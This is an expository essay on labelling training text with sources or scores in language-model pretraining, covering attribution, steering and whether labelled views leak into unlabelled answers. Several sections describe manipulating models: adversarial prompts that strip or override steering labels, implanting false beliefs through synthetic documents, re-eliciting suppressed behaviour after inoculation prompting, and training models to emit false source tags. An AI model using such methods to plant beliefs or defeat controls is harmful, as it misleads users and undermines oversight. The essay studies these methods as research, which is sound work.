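Suppose that the toxicity scorer and the personal-information scorer mark five sentences about dogs as follows.

| Sentence | Writer | Toxicity | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs belong on leads. | The Gazette's editor | good | good |
| Dogs need to run. | Ann Reed | good | good |
| Only an idiot lets a spaniel loose. | A reader | bad | good |
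| Only an idiot ties up a spaniel. | Another reader | bad | good |
| Tom Price wants dogs on leads. | Ann Reed | good | bad |

The toxicity marks separate polite sentences from rude ones, and both opinions about dogs appear in each group. The editor and Reed disagree, but their sentences have the same mark, so nobody can use that mark to ask for the editor's view. The personal-information marks are even less helpful for attribution. Names count as personal information, so the one sentence that says who holds an opinion is marked "bad", while the same opinion without a name is marked "good". A model that learned these marks well would tend to state opinions without saying whose they are.

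A score can also change the balance of opinions, even if the scorer has no interest in the subject. In his thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the distribution that conditional training aims at as

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text).

The first factor is the ordinary mixture of all the sources, and the second is the score. Multiplying them gives more weight to sources that score highly but leaves the sources mixed together.

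Suppose that sentences for and against leads are equally common in the corpus. If 90% of the sentences for leads are polite enough to count as "good", but only 60% of those against, the probability that a "good" sentence about leads favours them is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

After "bad", the probability that the model supports leads is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.20. A model that always starts with "good" supports leads 60% of the time, even though the town's text is evenly divided and the toxicity scorer doesn't measure views about dogs. The difference might come from a single opponent of leads who writes many bad-tempered letters.

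Scores also reflect a viewpoint. Detoxify was trained on people's judgements of online comments, using a definition of toxicity that includes remarks likely to make someone leave a discussion. People disagree about which remarks those are. PEP8 is one set of preferences about how Python should look. Conditional training therefore labels each document with a judgement based on such preferences, but does not label the author's own viewpoint.

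### Several scorers, each with a name

A developer could use more than one scorer and name each of them in the label. The Gazette's editorial might then begin like this:

```
GAZETTE EDITOR'S RATING: good
DOG CLUB'S RATING: bad

Dogs belong on leads everywhere in the city park.
```

These marks would separate the two sides, because the editor and the club rate the same sentence differently. If they judge each text independently, the formula becomes

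p(text | editor good, club bad) ∝ p(text) × p(editor good | text) × p(club bad | text).

Starting with this pair of ratings asks the model for text that the editor would approve and the club would reject.

Named scorers could also represent people who don't write, which author labels can't do. A resident who has never published anything could rate 200 sentences about the park, and a classifier trained on those ratings could score the whole corpus on her behalf. Running such classifiers takes fairly little compute because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a scorer can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. It is harder to collect enough ratings from each person to make the classifier accurate.

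However, approving of a text is different from agreeing with it. Maya Lund of the dog club might give a high rating to a fair and well-written case for leads even if she disagreed with it. The raters would need a clear question, such as whether they agree with the sentence. The number of possible labels also grows quickly as scorers are added. Ten scorers, each choosing between two marks, give 1,024 possible labels, many of which would be too rare for a model to learn much about.

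Several existing methods have parts of this design. In the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, the input named the rater, but the model had to predict the rating rather than write text the rater would like. SteerLM, which Castillo and colleagues adapted for one of their comparisons, puts a list of attributes and their levels before a response. The list names the qualities scored but not the person who scored them.

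Korbak notes that raters agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time in two well-known projects. He suggests that a more principled method would "marginalise over multiple world-views" when training a model, that is, average over them according to their probabilities. This would take disagreement into account but still produce a single signal. Keeping the world-views separate requires naming each one in the training text before any averaging.

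### Describing a text without judging it

Labels can score or describe a text without expressing approval of it. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note published by the open-dataset organisation LAION, Rallio (2023) proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis before every training text. Rallio compares them to film ratings and to the tags on fan-fiction sites that warn readers about a story's contents.

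The main argument for plain-language tags is transparency. Most developers keep their instructions and scoring models private, so outsiders can't tell why a chatbot answers a political question as it does. The tags would let auditors read how the developer had classified the training text, and let users choose the kind of text they want. People who disagree about a model's values could then debate specific classifications.

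LAION adapted an existing language model to read about 2,000 words of text and write the tags. Despite the title, the released models were existing base models that LAION trained further, with up to about two million tagged examples of 2,048 tokens each. Rallio gives a toy example, in which different tags produce a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, but reports no measurements. Google had already used labels when pretraining a large model, PaLM 2, by including control tokens in part of the pretraining data.

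A tag written in plain words is readable but not necessarily neutral. The tagging model must classify an article about the park as "local news", "opinion" or "animal welfare", and it may tag a view as controversial because the view is rare in its own training data. In LAION's example, the tagging model received only the body of a news article, so it could describe the content but couldn't reliably identify the publisher.

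To use a synopsis, the user also has to specify the opinion in advance, which a source label doesn't require. If the synopsis of the Gazette's editorial is "argues that dogs should be on leads", a model trained with it can write another article that argues for leads. With the Gazette's address as the label, the user can ask about dogs without knowing the Gazette's view, and the model supplies it. Descriptive tags are useful for getting a particular kind of text, but finding out what a source believes requires a label that identifies the source.

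### Tags that warn of harm

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label for harmful text as one part of a larger safety method. They had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web text for risk from 0 to 5, then ran two other classifiers on the pretraining data and kept the higher of the two scores. Keeping the higher score makes harmful text less likely to be missed. It also hides disagreement between the classifiers, because a text that both rate as dangerous can get the same score as a text that only one of them does.

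The harmfulness tag is a special token inserted into risky text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each position has a 5% chance of receiving the tag, so a 1,000-token passage contains about 50 tags. The model learns to predict the tag along with the words around it.

During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam extends several possible continuations at once and drops those after which the harmfulness tag has become likely. The model therefore predicts the label from the text, whereas Korbak's "good" token comes before the text and influences it. Tracing text to its source also requires predicting a label from the text, but the harmfulness tag gives a scorer's judgement and doesn't identify a source.

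Maini and colleagues report that their full method reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. That result doesn't isolate the tag's effect, because the method also included filtering, examples of refusals, lessons in morality and 100 billion tokens of rewritten text.

The rewriting shows how safety and attribution can conflict. In one example, a language model turned an archive's page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth into a conversation in which a parent tells a child that the picture is a reminder of a sad history. The new version keeps some of the history and adds a moral judgement that most people would share. But the speakers are invented, and the text no longer shows that it came from the archive. A source label would have to name the rewriting model as well as the archive, or it would attribute statements to the archive that it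 never made.

Sam and colleagues studied when to introduce this safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing the data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. They also trained a model only on safe text. Introducing the data at the start worked best with SafeBeam, a generation method that uses the tag, but with ordinary sampling the safest base models were those that got the data after 20% or 60%.

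The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. This supports the idea behind labels, that a model can benefit from learning about harmful text as long as something marks it as harmful. Safe and harmful text were also easier to tell apart from the model's internal state when the safety data started early, especially when it included tags. But models that started later also saw less safety data in total, which is the same problem as in Korbak's comparison with late marking. The results suggest that a label meant for use during generation should be present from the start, but an experiment that kept the number of labelled tokens constant would test this better.

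### A channel that the text cannot write to

When a label comes at the start of a text, the words after it can weaken its effect. In Korbak's attack experiments on personal information, the most effective prompt against the conditional model was a list of five email addresses. Although the "good" token came before the list, the model's responses had an average score of 0.058, worse than the 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the standard model. The list evidently made another address so likely that the token could not prevent it. The token worked much better against insults, with a worst toxicity score of 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the standard model.

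A source label competes with the rest of the text partly because of how attention works in a transformer. To predict a word, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and each set of weights adds up to one. The Gazette's address is a few tokens at the top of a page. As the text gets longer, hundreds of other tokens compete with it for weight, and some may point to a different source. Anyone who supplies part of the text can also write a false label. A quoted passage that contains "URL: dogclub.example" looks much like the developer's label.

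Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle, the model with a separate channel for its labels, to deal with this. Its main version has 3 billion parameters in two connected networks, an encoder that reads only the labels and a decoder that reads and writes the text. Every decoder layer uses the encoder's output through cross-attention, an additional attention step in which the weights go only to labels, so the text can't take attention away from them in this step. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so the text can't alter the encoder's representation of a label either. Each segment of about 256 tokens also has its own labels, so they don't get farther away as the text grows, the way a prefix does.

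The labels describe the text's content. The team obtained them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any point in a text. Many components correspond to a recognisable theme. The team started with 65,536 components from a model in Google's Gemma family and had another language model discard those that seemed inconsistent or hard to interpret. The team then grouped similar components and kept the groups that covered the corpus best, which left 844 features, each described in ordinary words.

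For each segment, a label can mark a feature as present, mark it as absent or leave it out. This is far more flexible than a choice between "good" and "bad", and that flexibility was part of the team's aim. A developer who picks a few labels before pretraining and later needs a different one would have to repeat the pretraining. A large descriptive vocabulary can instead express many requests that nobody planned for. The user can describe a concept in one sentence, and a small extra program converts it into a combination of features.

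When the user gives no instructions, Mancelle predicts the features of the next segment from the text so far and uses the prediction as the label, so the text indirectly influences the label channel. The team acknowledges that an attacker might exploit this, but expects that doing so would require access to the model's internals. The separation between text and labels mainly protects labels that someone sets deliberately.

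To test the steering, the team asked models to answer ordinary questions while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as electrical circuits. A language model judged how clearly the concept appeared. Mancelle did about as well as two much more heavily trained models of similar size that received the request in their prompts, but its answers were less fluent. Mancelle steered less strongly than one competitor, Pythia, an older model that the team had trained to follow such requests after pretraining.

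The separate channel's advantage appeared when an attacker added text meant to remove the concept. In an attack where another language model wrote and improved this text, Mancelle kept about 90% of its concept score, while the two heavily trained models kept 26% and 19%. The specially trained Pythia kept 85%, and since it had started with a higher score, it probably still expressed the concept at least as strongly as Mancelle. It did worse against stronger attacks. When the attacker could optimise the numerical inputs that represent the added text, it kept well under half of its score, while Mancelle kept about 80%. Attacks that directly changed the models' internal activity weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened other methods.

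To control for differences in training, the team also compared two smaller models trained on the same data with the same recipe, a 412-million-parameter Mancelle and an ordinary 399-million-parameter decoder-only model. The small Mancelle steered more strongly or more fluently, depending on the setting, and clearly outperformed the other model under all the attacks on the models' input.

This makes it unlikely that Mancelle's robustness comes from its training data alone. But the ordinary model had no feature labels in pretraining, so the two models differ in both the labels and the channel. A third model, pretrained with the same features as a prefix in the text, would show how much the channel contributes. If that model resisted attacks as well as Mancelle, the robustness would be due to labelled pretraining, and developers would not need a second network.

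These features describe content rather than authorship, so columns about dogs, parks and safety by the Gazette's editor and by Reed may have nearly the same features, unless one of the 844 happens to capture the disagreement. The vocabulary also depends on the models that produced it, so a distinction is hard to request if the autoencoder missed it or the reviewing model classed it as unclear.

The channel could carry source labels, with one entry in the encoder's vocabulary for each publisher. The team's practice of splicing unrelated passages together might also help. A developer could join the first half of a Gazette editorial to the second half of a dog-club newsletter and change the label at the join. After the join, the earlier text would suggest the wrong publisher, so the model would predict better by using the label. But a publisher's name reveals much less about the next passage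 than Mancelle's features do, so the model would gain less from using it.

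## Asking the model which source a claim came from

A model trained with labels at the start of each document has not been trained to trace a claim such as "dogs need to run" to its source. Its predictions still contain information about the source, which a short calculation can extract. Alternatively, a developer can train the model to write the name of a source after each claim.

### Scoring a sentence under every label

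The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

p(source | text) ∝ p(text | source) × p(source).

To find p(text | source), a tester puts one source's label in front of the sentence and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens. The tester repeats this for every label and multiplies each result by the prior, p(source), which is how probable that source seemed before anyone looked at the sentence.

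Keskar and colleagues did this with CTRL, whose control codes divide the training text into collections. They gave every code the same prior. The table shows the three highest-ranked collections for two contested claims. Names beginning with "r/" are Reddit forums, "eli5" stands for "explain like I'm five", and OpenWebText is a general collection of web pages.

| Sentence | With a full stop | Without a full stop |
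|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a real phenomenon | OpenWebText, r/changemyview, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/changemyview |
| Global warming is a lie | r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy, r/science | r/eli5, r/science, r/unpopularopinion |

Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie" took the conspiracy forum out of the top three and put the forum for simple explanations first. This is probably because the full stop is a token too, so its probability counts towards the score. Without it, the words might be the start of a longer sentence, such as "Global warming is a lie, according to my uncle".

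The science forum is in all four lists, so it ranks highly for both the claim and its denial. Keskar and colleagues note that contradictory statements often lead to the same sources, because competing claims tend to appear in the same discussions. For the sentence "I don't think women should be allowed to vote", the method ranked a Christian forum first and an atheist forum second. Members of either forum may have written similar sentences only to argue against them. They warn that the scores describe correlations in text and don't measure whether a claim is true. Comparing two opposing sentences under one forum's label, which is a form of selection, would better show which side that forum takes.

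### How the prior changes the answer

Suppose the training text contains 1,900 articles about dogs from the Gazette and 100 from the dog club's newsletter. "Dogs need to run" appears in 19 of the Gazette's articles (1%) and 10 of the club's (10%). With equal priors, the probability that the sentence came from the club is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91.

With priors that match each source's share of the articles, it is

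(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.34.

The most likely source changes from the club to the Gazette, although the model's scores for the sentence are the same. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The club published 10 of the 29 articles that contain the sentence, and this 34% share helps someone who wants to know where the model mostly encountered it. The 91% reflects how much more likely the club is to say it, so it is more useful for finding a typical supporter of the view.

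Keskar and colleagues chose equal priors because priors based on the training data gave too much weight to the largest collections. A small forum can therefore rank first even if it supplied very few of the sentences. Equal priors can be a poor choice in other uses. The language model in *DEMix Layers* (2021) has separate components for different domains and uses the same rule to estimate a text's domain as it processes the text. In one comparison, perplexity was 24.5 with equal priors, 21.9 with priors that the model kept updating, and 21.4 with priors estimated in advance from a sample of similar text.

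The method also needs a separate calculation for every label, which is practical for CTRL's dozens of codes but much less so for millions of web addresses.

### An identifier for every document

A model that can name the source of a claim doesn't need this search. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, to do this. They built a corpus called BioCite, with 100,000 short documents that each mix facts about two to four invented people, such as where they studied and worked. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of those people's surnames in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

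The training and test had three steps:

1. Continue pretraining the model on all the documents, with their identifiers.
2. Tune it on questions about half of the documents, so that it learns to answer and then give an identifier.
3. Ask about facts in the other half, and restrict its citations to identifiers that exist.

The last step is the real test, because the model has seen those documents and their identifiers but has never practised citing them.

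The team tried putting the identifier at the start of each document, at the end, and after every sentence. Most versions of the model learned the facts well, answering more than 80% of questions correctly, but only some could cite documents they had not practised citing. With the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, while a single identifier at the start or end worked poorly.

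Putting the identifier at the end of a document probably causes problems because the model learns to predict it after reading the whole document, whereas a question and answer contain only one fact. Khalifa and colleagues partly solved this by training the model to write out the rest of the document after its answer, before giving the identifier. This produced reasonable citations with one identifier per document, but the model had to generate more text for every answer.

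When two questions were about different people with the same surname, the model's ten most likely identifiers for each hardly overlapped, so it wasn't simply matching surnames. Random eight-digit identifiers also worked, though less well (39.8%).

Citation also depended on data augmentation, which here meant training on several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying individual facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, probably because a copied fact appears under several identifiers. The model then learns the fact better without linking it more strongly to any one document.

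Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose in every version, even without identifiers, because BioCite doesn't resemble normal prose. Putting identifiers after every sentence raised it most and increased the number of training tokens by about 80%. The version that wrote out the rest of the document raised perplexity much less, but still more than training without identifiers. To limit these effects, the team suggests adding identifiers only to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. This makes sense for facts, but people who want to trace opinions also need identifiers on unreliable sources.

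### Before the text or after it

A label before a document trains the model to estimate p(text | label), which is what selection requires. For tracing, the Gazette's editorial would need to look more like this:

```
Dogs belong on leads everywhere in the city park. ...

SOURCE: gazette.example
```

If the label comes after the text and counts in the loss, the model learns to predict the label from the text, p(label | text). *Beyond URLs* trained models this way and found that some kinds of label also sped up pretraining.

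A person who learns that Ann Reed wrote a column can usually answer both "What did Reed write?" and "Who wrote that column?" Language models are much worse at such reversals. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts in one order and tested them in the other. Ordinary next-token training gave almost no correct answers. Methods that trained the model to fill in hidden parts of a fact got 45% to 86% correct on facts about fictional celebrities. But when the researchers never hid the item that the reversed question asked for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this. The models also seemed to store the two directions separately.

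If labels behave like the first item in these facts, a model that has only read the Gazette's address before the text will be unable to produce the address when given the text. Changing the training data may reduce this failure. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such change raised success on reversed questions from nearly zero to 50% in a model with 1 billion parameters. Using Bayes' rule also avoids the problem, because the model only has to score text that follows a label.

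In Khalifa's experiment, putting the label first also made the model much less accurate at answering questions. The team suspects that the model had become dependent on seeing an identifier before it could recall anything. Gao and colleagues use their cooldown to prevent this dependence, but a cooldown doesn't train the model to name sources. A developer who wants to select sources and also trace claims to them should probably train with labels both before and after the text.

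### Real documents are harder

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Wikipedia pages, other web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, using titles as identifiers. When they added the title after each passage of up to 768 tokens, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations for the scientific papers were correct. Placing the title after each fact hardly helped.

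They then used other language models to write two kinds of practice questions. Some named a document and asked about its contents, while others required an answer that combined several documents and cited their titles. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6% for scientific papers and from 2.4% to 24.4% for the invented documents. On the invented documents, training with only the citation questions gave 21.6%, compared with 12.6% for only the questions about a named document. The gain on Wikipedia was smaller, from 24.1% to 30.9%, partly because a Wikipedia title is often the name of its subject. The practice material was about seven times as long as the original documents.

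Another experiment on the invented documents shows why adding titles was not enough. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the model's first choice of title was correct.

| Training | Given the whole document | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title after the text | 27.0 | 7.8 |
| The same text, repeated more often | 74.6 | 6.0 |
| With practice questions | 95.2 | 54.2 |

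Repetition taught the model to match titles to documents, but not to use those matches when answering questions. A model could therefore get an excellent score when a developer tests its tracing on Gazette editorials from its training data, yet be unable to identify the sources of its own claims.

Tracing is much easier when the sources are few and distinct. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each of five fine-tuning datasets its own tag and trained models to write the tag after an answer when the prompt began with a special token. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model named the right dataset 95.9% of the time on average, but a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that labelled the finished answers reached 98.0%. A correct tag therefore doesn't prove that the model has any record of where it learned something, since the subject and style may be enough to identify the dataset.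 The team leaves open whether the method could handle millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags to make fabricated claims more credible.

Other researchers leave the model's training text unlabelled and look for the source afterwards. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then ranked the documents by how likely they were to support a given answer. Their test included "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that matter. The best standard search method placed a valid source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a ranker trained on documents of this kind. Methods for tracing opinions need the same kind of test, because a column against dog leads uses most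 of the same words as a column for them.

### When forty newspapers make the same claim

Each fact in BioCite appears in exactly one document, so every question has one correct citation. Khalifa and colleagues leave claims with several sources to later work, but opinions usually have many sources. Suppose 40 newspapers each publish one editorial arguing that dogs belong on leads, and a model learns perfectly to predict the label after that claim. It gives each newspaper a probability of 2.5%, so the one it names is practically random. If the Gazette prints the claim ten times and the other 39 papers print it once each, the Gazette's probability rises to 10/49, or about 20%. A model that always gives its most probable answer will then name only the Gazette.

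Some tests involve more than one source. Mo and colleagues asked questions that required information from two tagged sources and sampled ten answers to each. They counted a success if both correct tags appeared anywhere in the ten answers, which their Llama model achieved 99.6% of the time. As they describe it, this measure doesn't penalize additional wrong tags. Huang and colleagues let a model cite several titles for one claim, and for long answers they checked whether the cited documents supported the claim. Under that measure, citing one of the forty newspapers can score as well as citing all of them.

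A tester who can see the model's probabilities could look at the whole distribution, not just the most likely source. An even spread over forty newspapers would show that the claim appeared in many places. But the spread would look the same if all forty had reprinted one agency's article, unless the label named the agency as the author. Even that label wouldn't show how many readers agreed with the article, and citing a newspaper that printed the claim to reject it could also be correct.

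## Whether labelled views stay out of unlabelled answers

Containment may fail even if every Gazette article in the training text carries the newspaper's address. The articles may still change how the model answers a question about dogs that names no source.

### One set of weights for every label

A model uses the same weights for text under every label and for text with none. When training raises the probability of "Dogs belong on leads" after the Gazette's address, it changes weights that also produce the unlabelled answers. If all the training text has labels, the loss depends only on predictions made after a label, so it doesn't determine what the model should answer without one.

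A tiny model shows how much this leaves open. Take the two publishers from the earlier example, where A calls a policy good in 90% of its articles and B in 20%. Suppose the model has just three adjustable numbers: *u*, which it always uses, and v_A and v_B, which it uses only after that publisher's label. Its prediction after publisher *s*'s label is

log-odds(good | label s) = u + vₛ,

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The correct values are 2.20 for A (odds of nine to one) and −1.39 for B (one to four). Setting *u* to 0, v_A to 2.20 and v_B to −1.39 fits both publishers perfectly. So does setting *u* to 5, v_A to −2.80 and v_B to −6.39. Without a label the model has only *u* to go on, so its unlabelled answer is 50% "good" in the first case and 99% in the second, with exactly the same loss.

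The training procedure determines which solution the model reaches. Suppose all three numbers start at zero and adjust at the same rate, in small steps. If the model trains only on A's articles, *u* and v_A receive equal corrections and both end at 1.10. The unlabelled answer is then 75% "good", although the model never saw A's opinion without A's label. If the model trains on both publishers, *u* ends at 0.27 and the unlabelled answer is 57% "good", so adding B's labelled articles lowers it by 18 percentage points.

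The leak shrinks if the model learns more through the label. If v_A and v_B adjusted ten times as fast as *u*, the unlabelled answer would be 55% with A alone and 52% with both. These figures aren't predictions for real models, whose billions of parameters don't divide so neatly, but they show that a model can fit every labelled document perfectly and still let labelled views leak into its unlabelled answers.

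### What the model learns in a cooldown

A cooldown on unlabelled text removes the ambiguity, because the loss then covers unlabelled predictions too. But in the two-publisher example, a complete cooldown on both publishers' articles brings the unlabelled answer to 76% "good", the same as training without labels.

In the tiny model, such a cooldown also makes selection worse. For the unlabelled answer to reach 76%, *u* must rise from 0.27 to 1.15. The labelled predictions also use *u*, so the answer after B's label rises from 20% to 38%. Mixing labelled and unlabelled text throughout training, as Fan and colleagues do, would avoid this because the model has to fit all three answers at once, but the unlabelled answer would still be 76%.

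A real cooldown is short and probably leaves the model's views somewhere between those that leaked from the labelled text and those of the full mixture. Gao and colleagues judged their cooldown mainly by benchmark scores, which don't measure a model's opinions.

### Documents with a warning at the top

Research on implanting false facts gives some idea of how well a label can keep a claim out of unlabelled answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 24 false claims, they had another language model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news to "egregious" falsehoods, such as a law of gravity based on the cube of the distance.

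The team counts a model as believing a claim if it answers and reasons as though the claim were true, even in tasks that don't mention it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test whether the model believed this, the team asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

In one experiment, every document began with a warning. A short version described the document as synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the more plausible ones. A more eye-catching warning, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective. Yet when asked whether the documents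 were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.

These warnings are labels in plain English, yet the claims they labelled carried over into the model's answers to test questions without warnings. The model could interpret a warning correctly and still absorb the claims that followed it. Its belief in the claims was equally strong whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all.

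Llama had already trained on a great deal of text about gravity, all of which contradicted the false law. Warnings seem to have helped only with egregious claims like this one, which conflicted strongly with what the model had already learned. If source labels work the same way, they will give the least protection on subjects that few other documents cover, such as the rules of one city park.

### Mentioning a claim less often

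The team's standard procedure already labelled every synthetic document with the same short tag, which was masked from the loss. Without this step, models tended to bring up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. One such claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in its trials. In the paper's illustration, someone asks what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and the answer includes Relyvrio as an example.

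Adding ordinary web pages to the training text made the claims come up less often in answers, and the masked tag reduced this further, especially for questions only distantly related to the claim. The claims still came up somewhat more often than in the original Llama's answers. Belief in them stayed about as strong as before. When the team included the tag in the loss instead of masking it, belief weakened, most clearly on two of the harder tests. The reason isn't obvious, but developers who want to keep such claims out of unrelated answers might investigate it.

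A test of containment therefore has to ask the model about the subject directly. A model trained on the Gazette might support dog leads every time somebody asks about them, yet never bring them up in conversations about cooking. A developer who checked only the cooking conversations could wrongly conclude that the label works.

What the tag helps to predict may explain the difference between mentioning the claim and believing it. Every document after the tag was about the implanted claim, and ordinary web pages hardly ever were, so the tag reliably predicted the subject. It didn't help predict whether the temperature would be 450°F or 350°F, because almost no untagged text in the training mixture gave a different temperature from the tagged documents. The team chose this tag over alternatives partly because they wanted the belief to survive. A label designed to keep the belief out of untagged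 answers might work better.

### Telling the model to pretend

One kind of framing did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with synthetic conversations, each beginning with an instruction that described the false story, identified it as false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer held the belief. In ordinary documents, an instruction to pretend fully prevented belief only in the egregious claims, although it weakened belief in the others on one test.

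Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed whatever part of the model handles role-play and left its normal answers alone. The instruction contained the whole story, so the model may simply have copied its answers from there and had little left to learn. Copying can't fully explain the result, though, because the longer warning also summarised the story and had little effect. The conversation format can't fully explain it either, since warnings placed in conversations without the instruction to pretend also failed for the plausible claims.

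Developers use a similar method to limit unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes finetuning a model on examples of an unwanted trait while adding an instruction that asks for that trait, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model. The model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. This worked only if the instruction's meaning suited the trait, and traits could still appear in ordinary answers.

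Other prompts can also bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most effective at restoring a suppressed behaviour put the model into an internal state similar to its state during the original training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than any resemblance in wording did. The study covered only two behaviours in one family of models, and its evidence is correlational. If labelled opinions behave the same way, a user could get the Gazette's view without typing its address, perhaps by writing a question in the style of a letter to the editor.

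### Tags with a track record

A meaningless tag can also change how much a model absorbs, if the training text gives it a history. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated this with facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias and wrote definitions made up of a tag, the alias and the real name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The experiment had three steps:

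1. Finetune a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. After one tag, the definitions always fit the answers, so if "xyz" is Cleopatra, "xyz" was a queen. After a second tag they never do, so an alias defined as Socrates might belong to somebody who lived in Britain.
2. Finetune the model on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, and no questions.
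3. Ask questions about the new aliases, without any tags.

Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from the first step. In the third step, it answered better about people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The team repeated the main experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, and calls the differences "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well, even though it made more use of those with the reliable tag.

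A label in the training text reduced that text's effect on unlabelled answers but did not eliminate it. In the first step, the unreliable definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definition. The team has no explanation for why, on the direct questions, definitions with a completely new tag had more effect than those with the reliable one. The reliable tag did have more effect when they combined the two rounds of training.

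The effect was stronger when the tag was a more reliable sign of accuracy. When each tag came with correct definitions half the time, the model treated the tags alike. When the link between tag and accuracy held for 95% of the people, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fit the answers it had seen. The effect grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

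Krasheninnikov's team found a partial explanation in the gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters. After the first step, a new definition with the reliable tag pushed the parameters in a direction closer to that of the matching questions than a definition with the unreliable tag did. The tag therefore seems to affect what the model learns from a text as it trains on it. In the standard setup, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity during a question couldn't predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. A model might therefore discount a source's claims and still be unable to name the source.

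Later work has interpreted this finding more than it has extended it to realistic text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes it as a kind of inference in which the model works out how reliable a source is by finding what best explains the rest of the training data. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of whether models can tell trustworthy sources from poor ones, suggests conditional pretraining as a possible way to teach this skill. Slocum and colleagues cite the tag experiment as their reason for varying source credibility, which had no strong effect in their setting.

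### Why a random string can do more than a plain warning

The two sets of experiments are consistent if a model learns to use a label only when the label has helped it predict other text in training. The unreliable tag was useful in this way because the model repeatedly saw definitions with that tag fail to match the answers. Slocum's warnings gave no such help during finetuning, since no other text contradicted the documents that carried them. Although the model could explain what a warning meant when asked, it had never had to use that knowledge to predict anything.

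The same idea could explain the exceptions. Ordinary pretraining had already included text that contradicted the egregious claims. Instructions to pretend may work because chat models have been trained to follow instructions that apply to a single conversation. A web address has no such built-in meaning, so a model would have to learn what a source label means from that source's record in the training data.

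This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it. Krasheninnikov's team compared two tags, whereas Slocum's team looked for a drop in a belief that 40,000 consistent documents had reinforced. An effect as small as a difference between tags could easily go undetected in Slocum's experiment. For a fairer comparison, researchers could first teach a model that the warning marks false claims, by training it on many documents with warnings, along with other text that refutes them, and on documents without warnings that other text confirms. They would then implant a new claim under the same warning and see whether the model still came to believe it.

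### From false facts to labelled opinions

Pretraining with source labels would let a model learn a track record for many sources. A large newspaper's web address, for example, would appear before thousands of articles that the rest of the corpus supports or contradicts. This record would measure how well the newspaper's text helps to predict other text, which is a reasonable guide to reliability on facts but mostly reflects how many other documents agree when the text is opinion.

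Suppose that most of the corpus favours dog leads. The Gazette's editorial then helps to predict many other documents, while the dog club's newsletter helps to predict few. If the model learns from this difference as it did from the random tags, its unlabelled answers will reflect the Gazette's view but not the dog club's. Labels would then contain minority opinions well but hardly contain majority opinions at all. Krasheninnikov's team raises a related concern, that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could gain influence because so much other text seems to support them.

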